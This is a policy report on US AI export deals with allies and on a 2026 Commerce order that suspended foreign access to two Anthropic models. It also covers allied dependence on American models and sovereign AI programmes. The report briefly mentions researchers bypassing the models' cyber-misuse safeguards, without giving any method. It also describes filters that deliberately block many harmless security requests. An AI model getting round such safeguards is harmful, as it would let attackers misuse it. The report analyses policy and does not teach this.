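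The United States signed "Technology Prosperity Deals" with the United Kingdom in September 2025 and with Japan and South Korea the following month. The deals are non-binding memoranda on AI, quantum computing and other fields. All three allies had less need to negotiate a quota because they were in the favoured tier and could buy from Nvidia directly. Nvidia announced in October 2025 that it would supply more than 260,000 chips to the South Korean government and several Korean companies, nearly as many as Qatar obtained a year later through a deal between governments.

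Unlike the Gulf announcements, the memoranda provide for CAISI to work with each partner's own AI institute, which in Britain is AISI, on measuring what models can do and developing standards for them. But the memoranda are non-binding and do not oblige any company to hand over a model. Politics can also interrupt the work. In December 2025 the United States suspended work on the British agreement over trade disputes that included Britain's digital services tax and food standards.

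### The conditions side by side

| Arrangement | Security | Commercial | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exports Program | No partners from countries of concern, cybersecurity plan, export compliance | American lead company, preference for American hardware, American control of closed models | None published |
| UAE | No Huawei equipment, protection against diversion, chip recipients approved by name | $1.4 trillion investment pledge | None published |
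| Saudi Arabia | Security requirements like Qatar's | $20 billion in deals announced the same month | None published |
| Qatar | Controls on physical and remote access, customer checks, monitoring by BIS | Part of a $1.2 trillion economic partnership | None published |
| Pax Silica | Trusted suppliers | Faster trade among members | None published |
| UK, Japan and South Korea memoranda | Protection of sensitive technology | Promotion of trade and investment | Voluntary cooperation between government institutes |

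The commercial column includes both formal requirements and promises that governments announced around the same time. Outsiders cannot tell whether Saudi Arabia would have lost its chips if the $20 billion had not materialised.

None of these eight arrangements, counting the three memoranda separately, has a published condition requiring model testing, incident reporting or a recognised safety framework. The full Gulf agreements are not public and could contain one. But Commerce listed access controls and customer checks when it wanted to show that the Qatar deal was rigorous, and it would have had little reason to leave out a testing requirement if the deal had one.

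The call for proposals comes closest to naming a framework. It refers applicants to the Cybersecurity Framework and a catalogue of security controls from NIST, the American standards agency. Both deal with protecting computer systems from attack. NIST also publishes an AI Risk Management Framework, which covers harm that AI systems might cause, but Commerce did not ask applicants to follow it.

A testing condition would matter more for QAI's share than for American companies running American models, which already come under the US review process created in June 2026. If QAI put 100,000 B200s in one place and ran them at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, in about 13 days it could train a model with more than 10^26 operations, the Diffusion Rule's threshold for controlling a model's weights. No published term of the deal would require an outsider to examine that model.

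The Exports Program offered an easier way to introduce testing than the Gulf talks did, because its conditions fall on sellers, many of them American companies that want the government's help. Commerce could have required a CAISI evaluation of every frontier model in a package without persuading any foreign government. The department had already imposed rules on where the model came from and who owned it.

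### The case for deals and the case against

A deal can be tailored to the recipient's circumstances, such as Qatar's cheap energy or the UAE's ties to Huawei, which a rule for more than a hundred countries cannot easily take into account. A negotiator can, for example, offer chips in exchange for the removal of Huawei equipment. A deal can also change as trust grows. In 18 months, the UAE went from the Diffusion Rule's middle tier to licence-free chips for approved companies, which is more access than good behaviour could have earned it under that rule.

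Negotiated deals may not be quicker than a tier system. Commerce approved chips for the Gulf while BIS was still struggling to replace the Diffusion Rule. But Qatar's chip deal came 18 months after its May 2025 economic agreement with President Trump, whereas a tier gives every country in it access on the same day. Bean points out that officials must negotiate each agreement and enforce its particular terms, which takes a lot of staff time. Commerce was already short of staff to run the Exports Program.

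The Exports Program may also add little. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warned against using it to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. If Salesforce would have sold the same software to the same ministry without help, the government has spent money and diplomatic effort without taking a sale from a Chinese competitor or gaining a new commitment from the buyer.

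The secrecy of the Gulf deals makes it hard to judge whether their terms are good. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX made a $2 billion investment using a digital currency from World Liberty Financial, a company affiliated with the Trump family. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, said that the Emirati royal behind MGX and G42 had also secretly bought 49 percent of World Liberty Financial. Neither the investment nor the alleged purchase shows that money influenced the export rule. But when a rule favours one foreign firm and the agreement behind it is secret, other allies have no good way to check whether money played a part.

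Deals also treat similar countries differently. The UAE is the only country in its new export group that belongs to none of the multilateral export control regimes, in which governments coordinate restrictions on sensitive goods. Israel, a much older American ally, is not in the group. BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) attributes the upgrade partly to the UAE's support for Operation Epic Fury, the American and Israeli campaign against Iran that began in February 2026. That support may have been a good reason to reward the UAE, but it has little to do with how well G42 guards its data centres.

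Suppliers can use the same bargaining power to make demands unrelated to AI. When the draft rule with its "matching investment" became public, Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official, worried that the government would use chip controls for "negotiation leverage with allies rather than for security." An ally can make only so many concessions in return for chips. If the United States asks for investment and military support first, asking for model testing as well will be harder. Nothing in the Gulf announcements suggests that it tried.

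## Access to models that the supplier's government can withdraw

A country's access to an American model over the internet is revocable, meaning that the supplier or its government can end it without the country's consent. A country that quarrels with Washington keeps any chips it has bought but may lose this access entirely.

Companies can withdraw most online software to some degree. They retire old products and close the accounts of customers who break their terms, but a customer can negotiate a notice period or sue for breach of contract. A contract is little help against a government order, because the company must obey it. Legion LegalTech, a legal software company with staff in Canada, lost access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 despite having a contractual right to use it, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026).

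The US government does not accept this risk for itself. In a memorandum that month, the Trump administration told its national security agencies to ensure that no company could, without the government's approval, disable an AI system their personnel depend on. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that a week later the administration made Anthropic disable a system that allied governments depended on, without their approval.

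### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5, released to the general public, had strong protections against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use its most capable models to find and fix flaws in important software.

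Some of those organisations were in allied countries. On 2 June, Anthropic had announced about 150 new Glasswing partners, which would bring the total to around 200, in more than 15 countries. The new partners reportedly included NATO and Samsung (9to5Mac, 2026). Anthropic chose partners whose software was so widely relied on that a successful attack could be catastrophic. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

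At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story in News Times. The requirement covered everyone who was neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, including Anthropic's foreign employees and the British government testers who had helped check Fable 5's safeguards before its release. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, because it could not check its users' nationality.

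The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that British hospitals, financial firms and government researchers had built Fable 5 into their work. The immediate damage seems to have been limited, because the model had been public for only three days and Anthropic's other models kept working. Glasswing partners probably lost more, since Anthropic considered Mythos 5 better than any other model at finding software flaws. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) says the loss stunted allies' cyber capabilities. The same order would have done much more harm a year after release, when hospitals had come to rely on the model.

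### Britain's request and the talks at Evian

Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend asking the White House to restore British access. A source close to President Trump told *The Telegraph* there was "zero chance" of that. Awesome Capital's *Trump officials won’t let G7 access Anthropic’s most advanced AI models* (2026) reproduces a *New York Post* report in which another official said an exemption even for a G7 ally would be "completely illogical". Officials also indicated that any relaxation of the ban would more likely apply to the whole world, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*.

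The refusal was hard to reconcile with the administration's chip policy. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, called the order "baffling" because the same administration had been loosening its chip controls on China. Chinese companies had been able to apply for H200 chips under case-by-case review since January, but in June Britain could not get the same review for access to an AI model.

The G7 leaders were meeting that week at Evian in France. At the opening dinner on Monday 15 June, several delegations discussed wider access to American models with US representatives, mainly Lutnick. Diplomats told Reuters that the idea was to admit "trusted partners", and one said these could be countries or companies, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. The difference matters to allies because a government with trusted status might decide for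 itself which of its hospitals and banks needed a model, whereas Washington would still make that choice if it kept a list of trusted companies.

*G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (Rose, 2026) reported that the G7 had proposed a trusted partnership to the heads of the AI companies. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis and warned of the "model risk" that arises when critical infrastructure depends on one provider.

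Lutnick's second letter, on 26 June, did create trusted partners. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had produced "significant progress" and that the company could release Mythos 5 to some of these partners. But *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reports that the partners were more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies. Ten days after the Evian talks, no allied government had obtained trusted status, and Fable 5 was still switched off.

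Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users around the world the next day. The allies' complaints may have helped, but Anthropic had also tightened its safeguards by then, and American customers, security experts and members of Congress had been complaining too.

### Two accounts of the cause

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. The government learned of their report shortly before issuing the order. The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious the problem was and whether Anthropic refused to fix it.

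Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports the administration's version, given by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. He said that the government told Anthropic about the bypass, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that it was not a serious risk and refused to fix it. Rozenshtein adds that Sacks compared the result to a working cyber weapon and accused the company of putting its product ahead of safety. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior official who told Politico that the administration turned to export controls only after officials had spent hours "begging" Anthropic to cooperate.

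Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the bypass was narrow and had exposed a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could find without any bypass. Anthropic also complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence. After two weeks of tests, the company reported that several less capable models, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, had found the same flaws. The Amazon report also contained one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could reproduce it.

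The published evidence favours Anthropic's account of how serious the bypass was, although much of it comes from the company itself. About 80 security executives and experts agreed in an open letter that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good". Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and he named CAISI as the body that assesses models (S&P Global, 2026). But Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the changes and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Officials could still have reasoned that a narrow bypass, found within days of release, made a broader one more likely, though no tester had found a broad one by the end of June.

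Whether Anthropic refused to act is harder to settle. Amodei and senior officials had tense calls in the day before the order, so the company had some warning. Amodei may have argued that the problem was too small to justify withdrawing the model, and officials may have taken that as a refusal to act. Anthropic then fixed the problem by training a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though the filter also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

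Neither account explains why the order applied only to foreigners. An American criminal could use a bypass as easily as a foreign criminal could, and Americans could still legally use both models. Semafor reported another concern, that someone in China might have gained access to Mythos, which would better explain a ban on foreign use. The order may also have been limited to foreigners because officials used export law. Under that law, Commerce can stop a company from supplying foreigners but cannot recall an unsafe product at home. If officials have only export law to use against a dangerous model, they have to treat the danger as foreign, and allies lose access.

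Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes speculation that the government was instead targeting Anthropic, which the Pentagon had already labelled a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military use of its models. That motive would worry allies, since they could lose a model because of a quarrel that did not involve them.

### The legal grounds

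Lutnick imposed the requirement through one of BIS's "is informed" letters. Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to block sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), he based this one on two provisions:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows Commerce to set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
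- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations allows BIS to require a licence for any item the regulations cover, if there is an unacceptable risk that it will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but knows of no precedent for using section 744.22 against every foreigner regardless of country or purpose. The provision is about Chinese and Russian spies, which makes it an odd basis for cutting off users such as a hospital in Leeds.

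The order also depended on treating the use of a model as an export. BIS's opinions on cloud services from 2009, 2011 and 2014 suggested that remote use is not an export, because the user does not receive the software's code or the technology behind it. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend BIS's authority to remote access, which suggests its members thought BIS lacked that authority.

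Commerce could argue that access to a model gives away controlled technology, because users can train a new model on its answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of copying its models' abilities this way. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this with the rules for ordinary software. Programmers write source code, and a computer runs a translated version called object code. An expert can laboriously reconstruct something like the source code from the object code, but giving object code to a foreigner in the United States still does not count as an export under the deemed-export rule. By the same reasoning, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should turn a model's answers into controlled technology.

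Rozenshtein also raises the possibility that some individual answers count as controlled technology because they contain information necessary for making a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. This would support restricting dangerous answers, but it would not obviously support restricting a user who wants a letter translated. Lutnick's order named the two models and did not mention particular kinds of answer.

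The legal basis for the June order was section 744.22, though some commentary mistakenly names ECCN 4E091, the Diffusion Rule's entry for the weights of large closed models. Lutnick did not cite that entry, and section 744.22 applies to any item under the regulations, whether or not it has its own entry on the control list. The entry also exempted American companies' foreign staff and gave British and French companies a way to receive weights, while the order shut out all of them. The confusion may have arisen because the unenforced entry was still in the printed regulations in June, months before the Bureau of Industry and Security removed it.

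The procedure was contentious too. On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House wrote to Lutnick to ask whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process in section 4817, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Kessler later testified that there had been no interagency review and that "is informed" letters did not require one. The State Department, which helps review ordinary export licences, therefore had no formal vote, and the American diplomats who would hear an ally's complaint might have had no part in the decision.

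Legion sued on 23 June in federal court in Washington, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the government's authority. It dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), so no judge ruled on whether using a model is an export. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. Commerce can therefore argue again that using a model is an export, and another order lasting less than three weeks may also end before a court rules.

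### Trust by nationality, organisation or use

A French engineer who maintains an American hospital's computer systems might want a frontier model to help her find weaknesses in them before an attacker does.

Under the order of 12 June, she could have used both models as a permanent resident but neither on a work visa, even with the same job and employer. To apply such a rule, someone must know the nationality of every user. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises Anthropic's customers to consider whether they need controls for this. HSF Kramer report that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality.

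Better nationality checks could leave allies worse off. In June, American customers lost access to the models along with everyone else, so they had good reason to demand it back. If Anthropic can tell users' nationalities next time, it could cut off only foreign users, and there would be less pressure within the United States to end the ban.

The letter of 26 June based access on organisations rather than nationality. Tech Policy Press reported that it exempted foreign employees of the listed institutions and of Anthropic. If the engineer's hospital was on the list, she could use Mythos 5 on any visa. This is more sensible than sorting by passport, because a hospital can vet its staff, control their accounts and answer for what they do. But it favours institutions large enough to get noticed, and a small hospital may need the help more. A hospital in Lyon could not use Mythos 5 under the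 June list, although a rule based on organisations need not exclude foreign ones. Before the order, Glasswing had included foreign organisations, some of them in healthcare.

Fable 5's automated filters check each request and answer for how the model is being used, and they apply the same rules to the engineer, her American colleagues and the hospital in Lyon. But defenders and attackers often ask for the same thing, and Anthropic deliberately set the filters to block many requests that are probably harmless. When the engineer asks Fable 5 to look for weaknesses, the filters may block the request and pass it to Opus 4.8, an older model. This approach is fair between countries but frustrating for people who do security work, which is a good reason to offer some of them Mythos 5 as well.

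| User | By nationality (12 June) | By organisation (26 June, Mythos 5) | By use (Fable 5's filters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| French engineer on a work visa, listed American hospital | Barred | Allowed | Routine work allowed, security work often blocked |
| The same engineer, unlisted American hospital | Barred | Barred | The same |
| French security team at a hospital in Lyon | Barred | Barred | The same |
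| American criminal with an ordinary account | Allowed | Barred | Attacks blocked unless a bypass works |

The requests an ally can usefully make depend on how Washington restricts access. If it restricts access by nationality, the ally needs an exemption for its citizens, which Britain requested and did not get. If it restricts access by organisation, the ally needs its organisations on the approved list. If it restricts access by use, the ally would want a say in what the filters block. That is much closer to a joint safety standard, because the same limits protect people in every country.

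### The arrangements since July 2026

The US government now relies mostly on a voluntary process backed by a threat. Under a presidential order of 2 June, developers can show the government a frontier model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose trusted partners for early access. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they do not take part. HSF Kramer reasonably questions how voluntary the process is.

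OpenAI had already accepted a staged release at the government's request. On 26 June it gave a small group of partners access to its new GPT-5.6 models, after telling officials who the partners were. It called this a short-term step and said it expected to widen access within weeks. For an ally, a delay does less harm than a withdrawal, since no hospital yet depends on the model, but a delay can still leave foreign defenders without a tool that American defenders already have.

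The future of allied places in Glasswing was less clear. When Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, Anthropic had restored Mythos 5, its most powerful model, only to a set of American organisations. It said it was still coordinating with the government on access for its other partners, including the international ones, even though the licence requirement had ended. A day later it announced that both models were back, but it did not say how many foreign partners had Mythos 5 again. The places also belong to organisations, so a foreign government whose power company has one cannot transfer it to a hospital or insist that Anthropic keep it open.

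Anthropic's other promises were mainly to the US government. It will give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about serious bypasses, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Commerce lifted the controls after the company agreed to a set of security commitments. The episode produced some safety measures, but allied governments had no part in them.

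A more widely useful result may be the scale that Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to rate how serious a bypass is. It would score a bypass on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, the June bypass would score low for added ability, because weaker models could do the same things. British or French testers could use the scale too, so an ally could at least judge whether a shutdown was proportionate. But companies are writing it, and nothing obliges Commerce to consult it before sending another letter.

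The government has not turned the June order into a general rule. In November, BIS dealt with remote access by restricting sales of chips to data centres, as Morrison Foerster explain, so it did not have to treat the use of a model as an export. Kessler has said he expects more rules on model releases. Until a rule sets out when Commerce may withdraw a model and how much notice it must give, a foreign hospital can prepare mainly by keeping a second model ready, preferably one it can run on its own machines.

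## Dependence on a foreign supplier and sovereign AI programmes

Two hospitals can buy the same model from the same American company and depend on it to very different degrees. If the company switches the model off, a hospital that can move its work to a model on its own servers within a week will be in much less trouble than one with no alternative.

### Sensitivity and vulnerability

In *Power and Interdependence* (1977), Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye distinguished a country's sensitivity from its vulnerability. Sensitivity is how much, and how quickly, a change abroad harms the country before it has altered its own policies. Vulnerability is the harm that remains after it has adjusted. In their example, two countries each import 35 percent of their oil, so a price rise hurts both about equally at first. If one can switch to domestic oil at moderate cost and the other cannot, the second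 is more vulnerable.

Dependence on a foreign model has the same two parts, and the total loss also depends on how long the adjustment takes:

Loss = s × t + v × (T − t)

The cut-off lasts T days, and the user needs t of them to adjust. The user loses s per day while adjusting (its sensitivity) and v per day afterwards (its vulnerability). The formula leaves out the cost of preparing a replacement.

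The share of a country's work that runs on foreign models is a poor measure of its dependence because it doesn't account for how easily those models could be replaced. A ministry that sends every request to an American model may not depend on it much if it keeps a good replacement. Dependence may be high even if a ministry uses the model for only one task, when no other model can do that task.

### Chokepoints

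Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman's *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) explains how a state can exploit other countries' dependence on the networks that carry money and data. These networks have a few busy hubs, and a state with legal power over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut off an adversary (the "chokepoint effect"). One of the paper's cases is SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between the world's banks. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury used SWIFT's records to trace terrorist money. In 2012, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under European sanctions that Washington had pressed for.

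Woodward and Rogoyski apply this theory to frontier AI, where the hub is a handful of products and the cloud systems that serve them. They see the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models as a chokepoint closing.

The comparison with SWIFT somewhat overstates the supplier's power. A bank needs SWIFT because other banks use it, so it cannot leave on its own, whereas a hospital can change models without waiting for other hospitals. The hospital's difficulty is finding a frontier model outside American jurisdiction. The US Commerce Department could send OpenAI and Google the same letter it sent Anthropic, so a second American supplier protects the hospital if Washington has a dispute with one company, but not if it has a dispute with the hospital's own government.

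The panopticon effect gets less attention, but it matters for security work because a cyber-defence agency that asks a foreign-hosted model to examine its networks sends information about its weak points abroad. Running a model domestically removes both this exposure and the risk that a foreign supplier cuts off access.

### Where the supplier depends on others

The United States depends on foreign companies too. ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the smallest features on advanced chips, and TSMC needs them to make Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. American AI companies also earn growing revenue abroad, which Woodward and Rogoyski count as a commercial reason not to cut foreigners off.

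American dependence on allied suppliers takes effect much more slowly than an ally's dependence on a frontier model. If the Dutch government stopped ASML's exports, the machines already in factories would keep making chips, at least until they needed parts or repairs. American sensitivity would be low, but American vulnerability would be high, because nobody else could supply the next machine for years. An ally that loses a frontier model feels the loss at once, though it may replace much of what it lost within weeks. Only the ally would therefore suffer much in a dispute that lasted 18 days.

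The Dutch government's control over ASML is also incomplete. ASML's machines contain American parts, including a light source from its subsidiary in San Diego, which gives the US government some say over where the machines go. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) divide the supply chain into 14 layers and 137 elements, and caution that a government does not control an activity just because a company is headquartered or does the work in its country. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the chain, but only one of the recorded activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnam hosts four activities, while Vietnamese companies hold one position.

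Taiwan could do the United States the most damage, but it is unlikely to try because it relies on American weapons for its defence. Foreign revenue restrains companies more than governments. Anthropic bore the commercial cost of the June order, but the Commerce Department decided when to lift it. An ally that buys a lot of American AI therefore gains a company that will argue its case in Washington, but it cannot veto the US government's decisions.

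### How far behind the fallback is

The usual replacement for a withdrawn model is an open-weight one, because nobody can switch off a copy that the user already holds. But open-weight models are less capable than the best closed ones. Researchers usually measure the gap as the time between a closed model first reaching a test score and an open model matching it.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open and closed models with an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day every day because no better open model came out. A fallback that a government tested and stored in November is therefore a month further behind by December.

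The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so an ally that refused to use Chinese models would have given up another 12 weeks of progress. Ergo is still a good hedge against an American cut-off once an ally has downloaded it.

Open-weight models seem to lag further behind closed ones on cyber work than on capabilities in general. Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI had put the average lag in general capabilities since January at four months. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts two slightly older open models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The two cyber estimates come from different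 tests, so Barry's higher figure does not mean that the gap has started to widen again.

Some allied users would lose more than Raschka's figures show, because he counts only publicly available closed models. This leaves out Mythos 5, which defence teams in Project Glasswing use.

### An 18-day cut-off

Suppose a national cyber-defence team uses a frontier model to look for serious flaws in government software, and then loses it for 18 days, about as long as Fable 5 was off in June. The team finds ten flaws a day with the frontier model, six with an open-weight fallback and one by hand. Its sensitivity, s, is nine flaws a day, and its vulnerability, v, is four.

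The figure of six is a guess, but a joint British and American test of Kimi K3 in July gives it some basis. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a simulated network attack, about 60 percent of the 28.5 averaged by the leading American models.

The table shows how many flaws the team would miss while the model was off if it had no fallback, if it needed two weeks to set one up, and if it had prepared one that took two days to start.

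| | 18-day cut-off | One-year cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| No fallback | 162 | 3,285 |
| Fallback working after 14 days | 142 | 1,530 |
| Fallback working after 2 days | 82 | 1,470 |

In the short cut-off, an unprepared team does hardly better than a team with no fallback. Preparation lets the team find 60 more flaws, which is 42 percent of the unprepared team's loss. Over a year, the gain is still 60 flaws, but that is only 4 percent of the loss, and the quality of the fallback matters far more. If the prepared team's open-weight model found eight flaws a day instead of six, the team's loss over a year would fall from 1,470 flaws to 744.

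The result also depends on the kind of work. Woodward and Rogoyski think that much defensive work, such as sorting through logs, reviewing code and deciding which patches to install first, does not need a frontier model. For those tasks v may be close to zero. For the most severe browser attacks, which Kimi K3 never managed in July, v would be nearly as large as s. Once its usual model returns, the team can look for the flaws it missed, provided an attacker has not found them first.

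Switching within two days takes considerable preparation. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 linked chips, so a team with the weights but no suitable machines would have to rent them, possibly from an American cloud company. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store the weights themselves, own enough chips to run them, and practise the switch regularly.

They recommend storing the weights partly because the fallback also has political risks. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Washington debated banning open weights during the summer and decided against it. A ban could have closed the American websites where most people download models, without affecting copies already on a ministry's disks. Relying on open weights also has a safety drawback. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026),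 writing for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, found that Z.ai had released the model without meaningful safeguards, though they accept that it can also help defenders.

### What sovereign AI covers

Many governments want more than a fallback and describe their plans as sovereign AI. The term can mean anything from complete self-sufficiency to a preference for local suppliers in government contracts. CNAS counts a project as sovereign AI if a government backs it, ties it explicitly to national strategic interests, and makes a material public investment in domestic compute, models or data.

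By that definition, there was one project in January 2023. The index's first edition listed 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions, according to *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (2026) by Chavez, a co-author of the index. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) raised the total to 184 projects in 67 countries by the middle of the year, but 40 percent of those countries have only one project.

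A state can try to control any of six layers:

- **Chips.** This means designing and manufacturing the processors. No country can make frontier chips with only its own companies, tools and factories, and that includes the United States.
- **Data centres.** A government can own the building, the power supply and the machines inside, and still have to buy every machine from Nvidia.
- **Training.** Some countries train a model from scratch. Others fine-tune an open-weight model, which means training it further on local data.
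- **Running models.** The state needs weights, enough chips to serve its users, and staff who can keep the system working.
- **Data.** Control here covers both the material that trains a model and the requests that people send to it. Mozilla describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds Māori speech models under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them.
- **Evaluation.** A state that can test models knows what its own and other countries' systems can do, even if it builds none.

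CNAS classifies 59 percent of sovereign AI projects as infrastructure, 32 percent as models and 9 percent as data. It has no category for evaluation. Infrastructure accounted for 80 percent of the projects added in the first half of 2026, so governments are increasingly buying the part of AI for which they rely most on American hardware.

### Seven programmes compared

The figures below for the UAE, the EU and the UK come mainly from Woodward and Rogoyski, and those for South Korea's A.X K1 model from CNAS. The money column mixes spending, plans and private investment, so its entries are not comparable.

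| Programme | Money | Compute | Models | Main foreign parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | About $148 billion invested at home and abroad since early 2024 | Five-gigawatt campus planned; Abu Dhabi cloud with over 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips | Falcon | Chips, cloud operators, US export conditions |
| EU | €200 billion target, public and private | Four or five planned sites of about 100,000 chips each | Mainly from companies and member states | Chips |
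| UK | £2 billion for public compute, £500 million for domestic firms, £1.1 billion hardware plan | 21 exaFLOPS of public AI compute | National open-weight model due in late 2026 | Chips, frontier models |
| France (Mistral) | €1.7 billion raised in September 2025 | 18,000 Nvidia chips planned in 2025 | Mistral's open and closed models | Chips |
| Japan | ¥10 trillion plan for chips and AI to 2030 | Subsidised domestic cloud computing | LLM-jp and others | Chips, chipmaking equipment |
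| South Korea | Undisclosed for A.X K1 | Up to 1,536 Nvidia H200s for A.X K1 | A.X K1 and others | Chips |
| India | About $1.25 billion over five years, announced in 2024 | About 38,000 subsidised chips by late 2025 | Sarvam, Param2 | Chips, some foreign capital |

CNAS attributes nearly two-thirds of disclosed spending on sovereign AI to the UAE and Japan, and roughly 90 percent to the ten biggest spenders. It warns that these totals include everything from early announcements to money already spent.

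Sovereign AI programmes look weaker when measured by compute than by budget. Most of Britain's public AI compute is in Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation. OpenAI had about 300 times as much compute at the end of 2025. The EU's planned sites would be much larger than Isambard-AI, but Woodward and Rogoyski note that Colossus 2, one of the American data centres of SpaceX's AI division, already has about 550,000 chips. European companies also pay roughly twice the American price for electricity.

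France is unusual because its best-known effort, Mistral, is a private company that other countries depend on. In the CNAS index, Mistral's models tie with Google's Gemma as the second most common starting point for national models, after Meta's Llama. ASML, Europe's strongest company in the chip supply chain, led Mistral's 2025 funding round and invested €1.3 billion of the €1.7 billion raised. Mistral is Europe's strongest model developer, but it still trains on Nvidia chips.

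Japan is trying to reduce its dependence on foreign chipmakers. A state-backed company, Rapidus, plans to make advanced chips in Hokkaido from 2027, using manufacturing technology it developed with the American company IBM and lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. If the plan works, Japan will depend less on Taiwan for chips but about as much as before on the Netherlands for the machines that make them.

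South Korea has been strict about what counts as a domestic model. In January 2026 its science ministry dropped the cloud business of the internet company Naver from the national model programme, partly because its entry used weights from Alibaba's Qwen. The UAE has been more relaxed. It removed Huawei's equipment to satisfy Washington, but the American conditions on hardware evidently did not extend to downloaded weights, since CNAS lists the UAE among the countries with a sovereign project built on Qwen.

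India has 11 sovereign AI projects, more than any other country, and concentrates on models for its own languages in fields such as health and education. The UAE is financing a supercomputer in India that uses American chips, so India's sovereign AI programme is partly funded by foreign investment.

Foreign companies take part in most of these projects. When CNAS published the index in April, about 70 percent of tracked projects had at least one foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partnerships involved an American company. By the August update, the share with a disclosed foreign partner had fallen to 63 percent, but the American proportion was still four-fifths, so about half of all tracked projects have a known American partner.

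The newer projects are probably less independent than the fall suggests. CNAS names only South Korean partners for A.X K1, but the consortium trained it entirely on Nvidia chips. A project with no foreign partner can still need an American export licence to grow.

### Running models and training them

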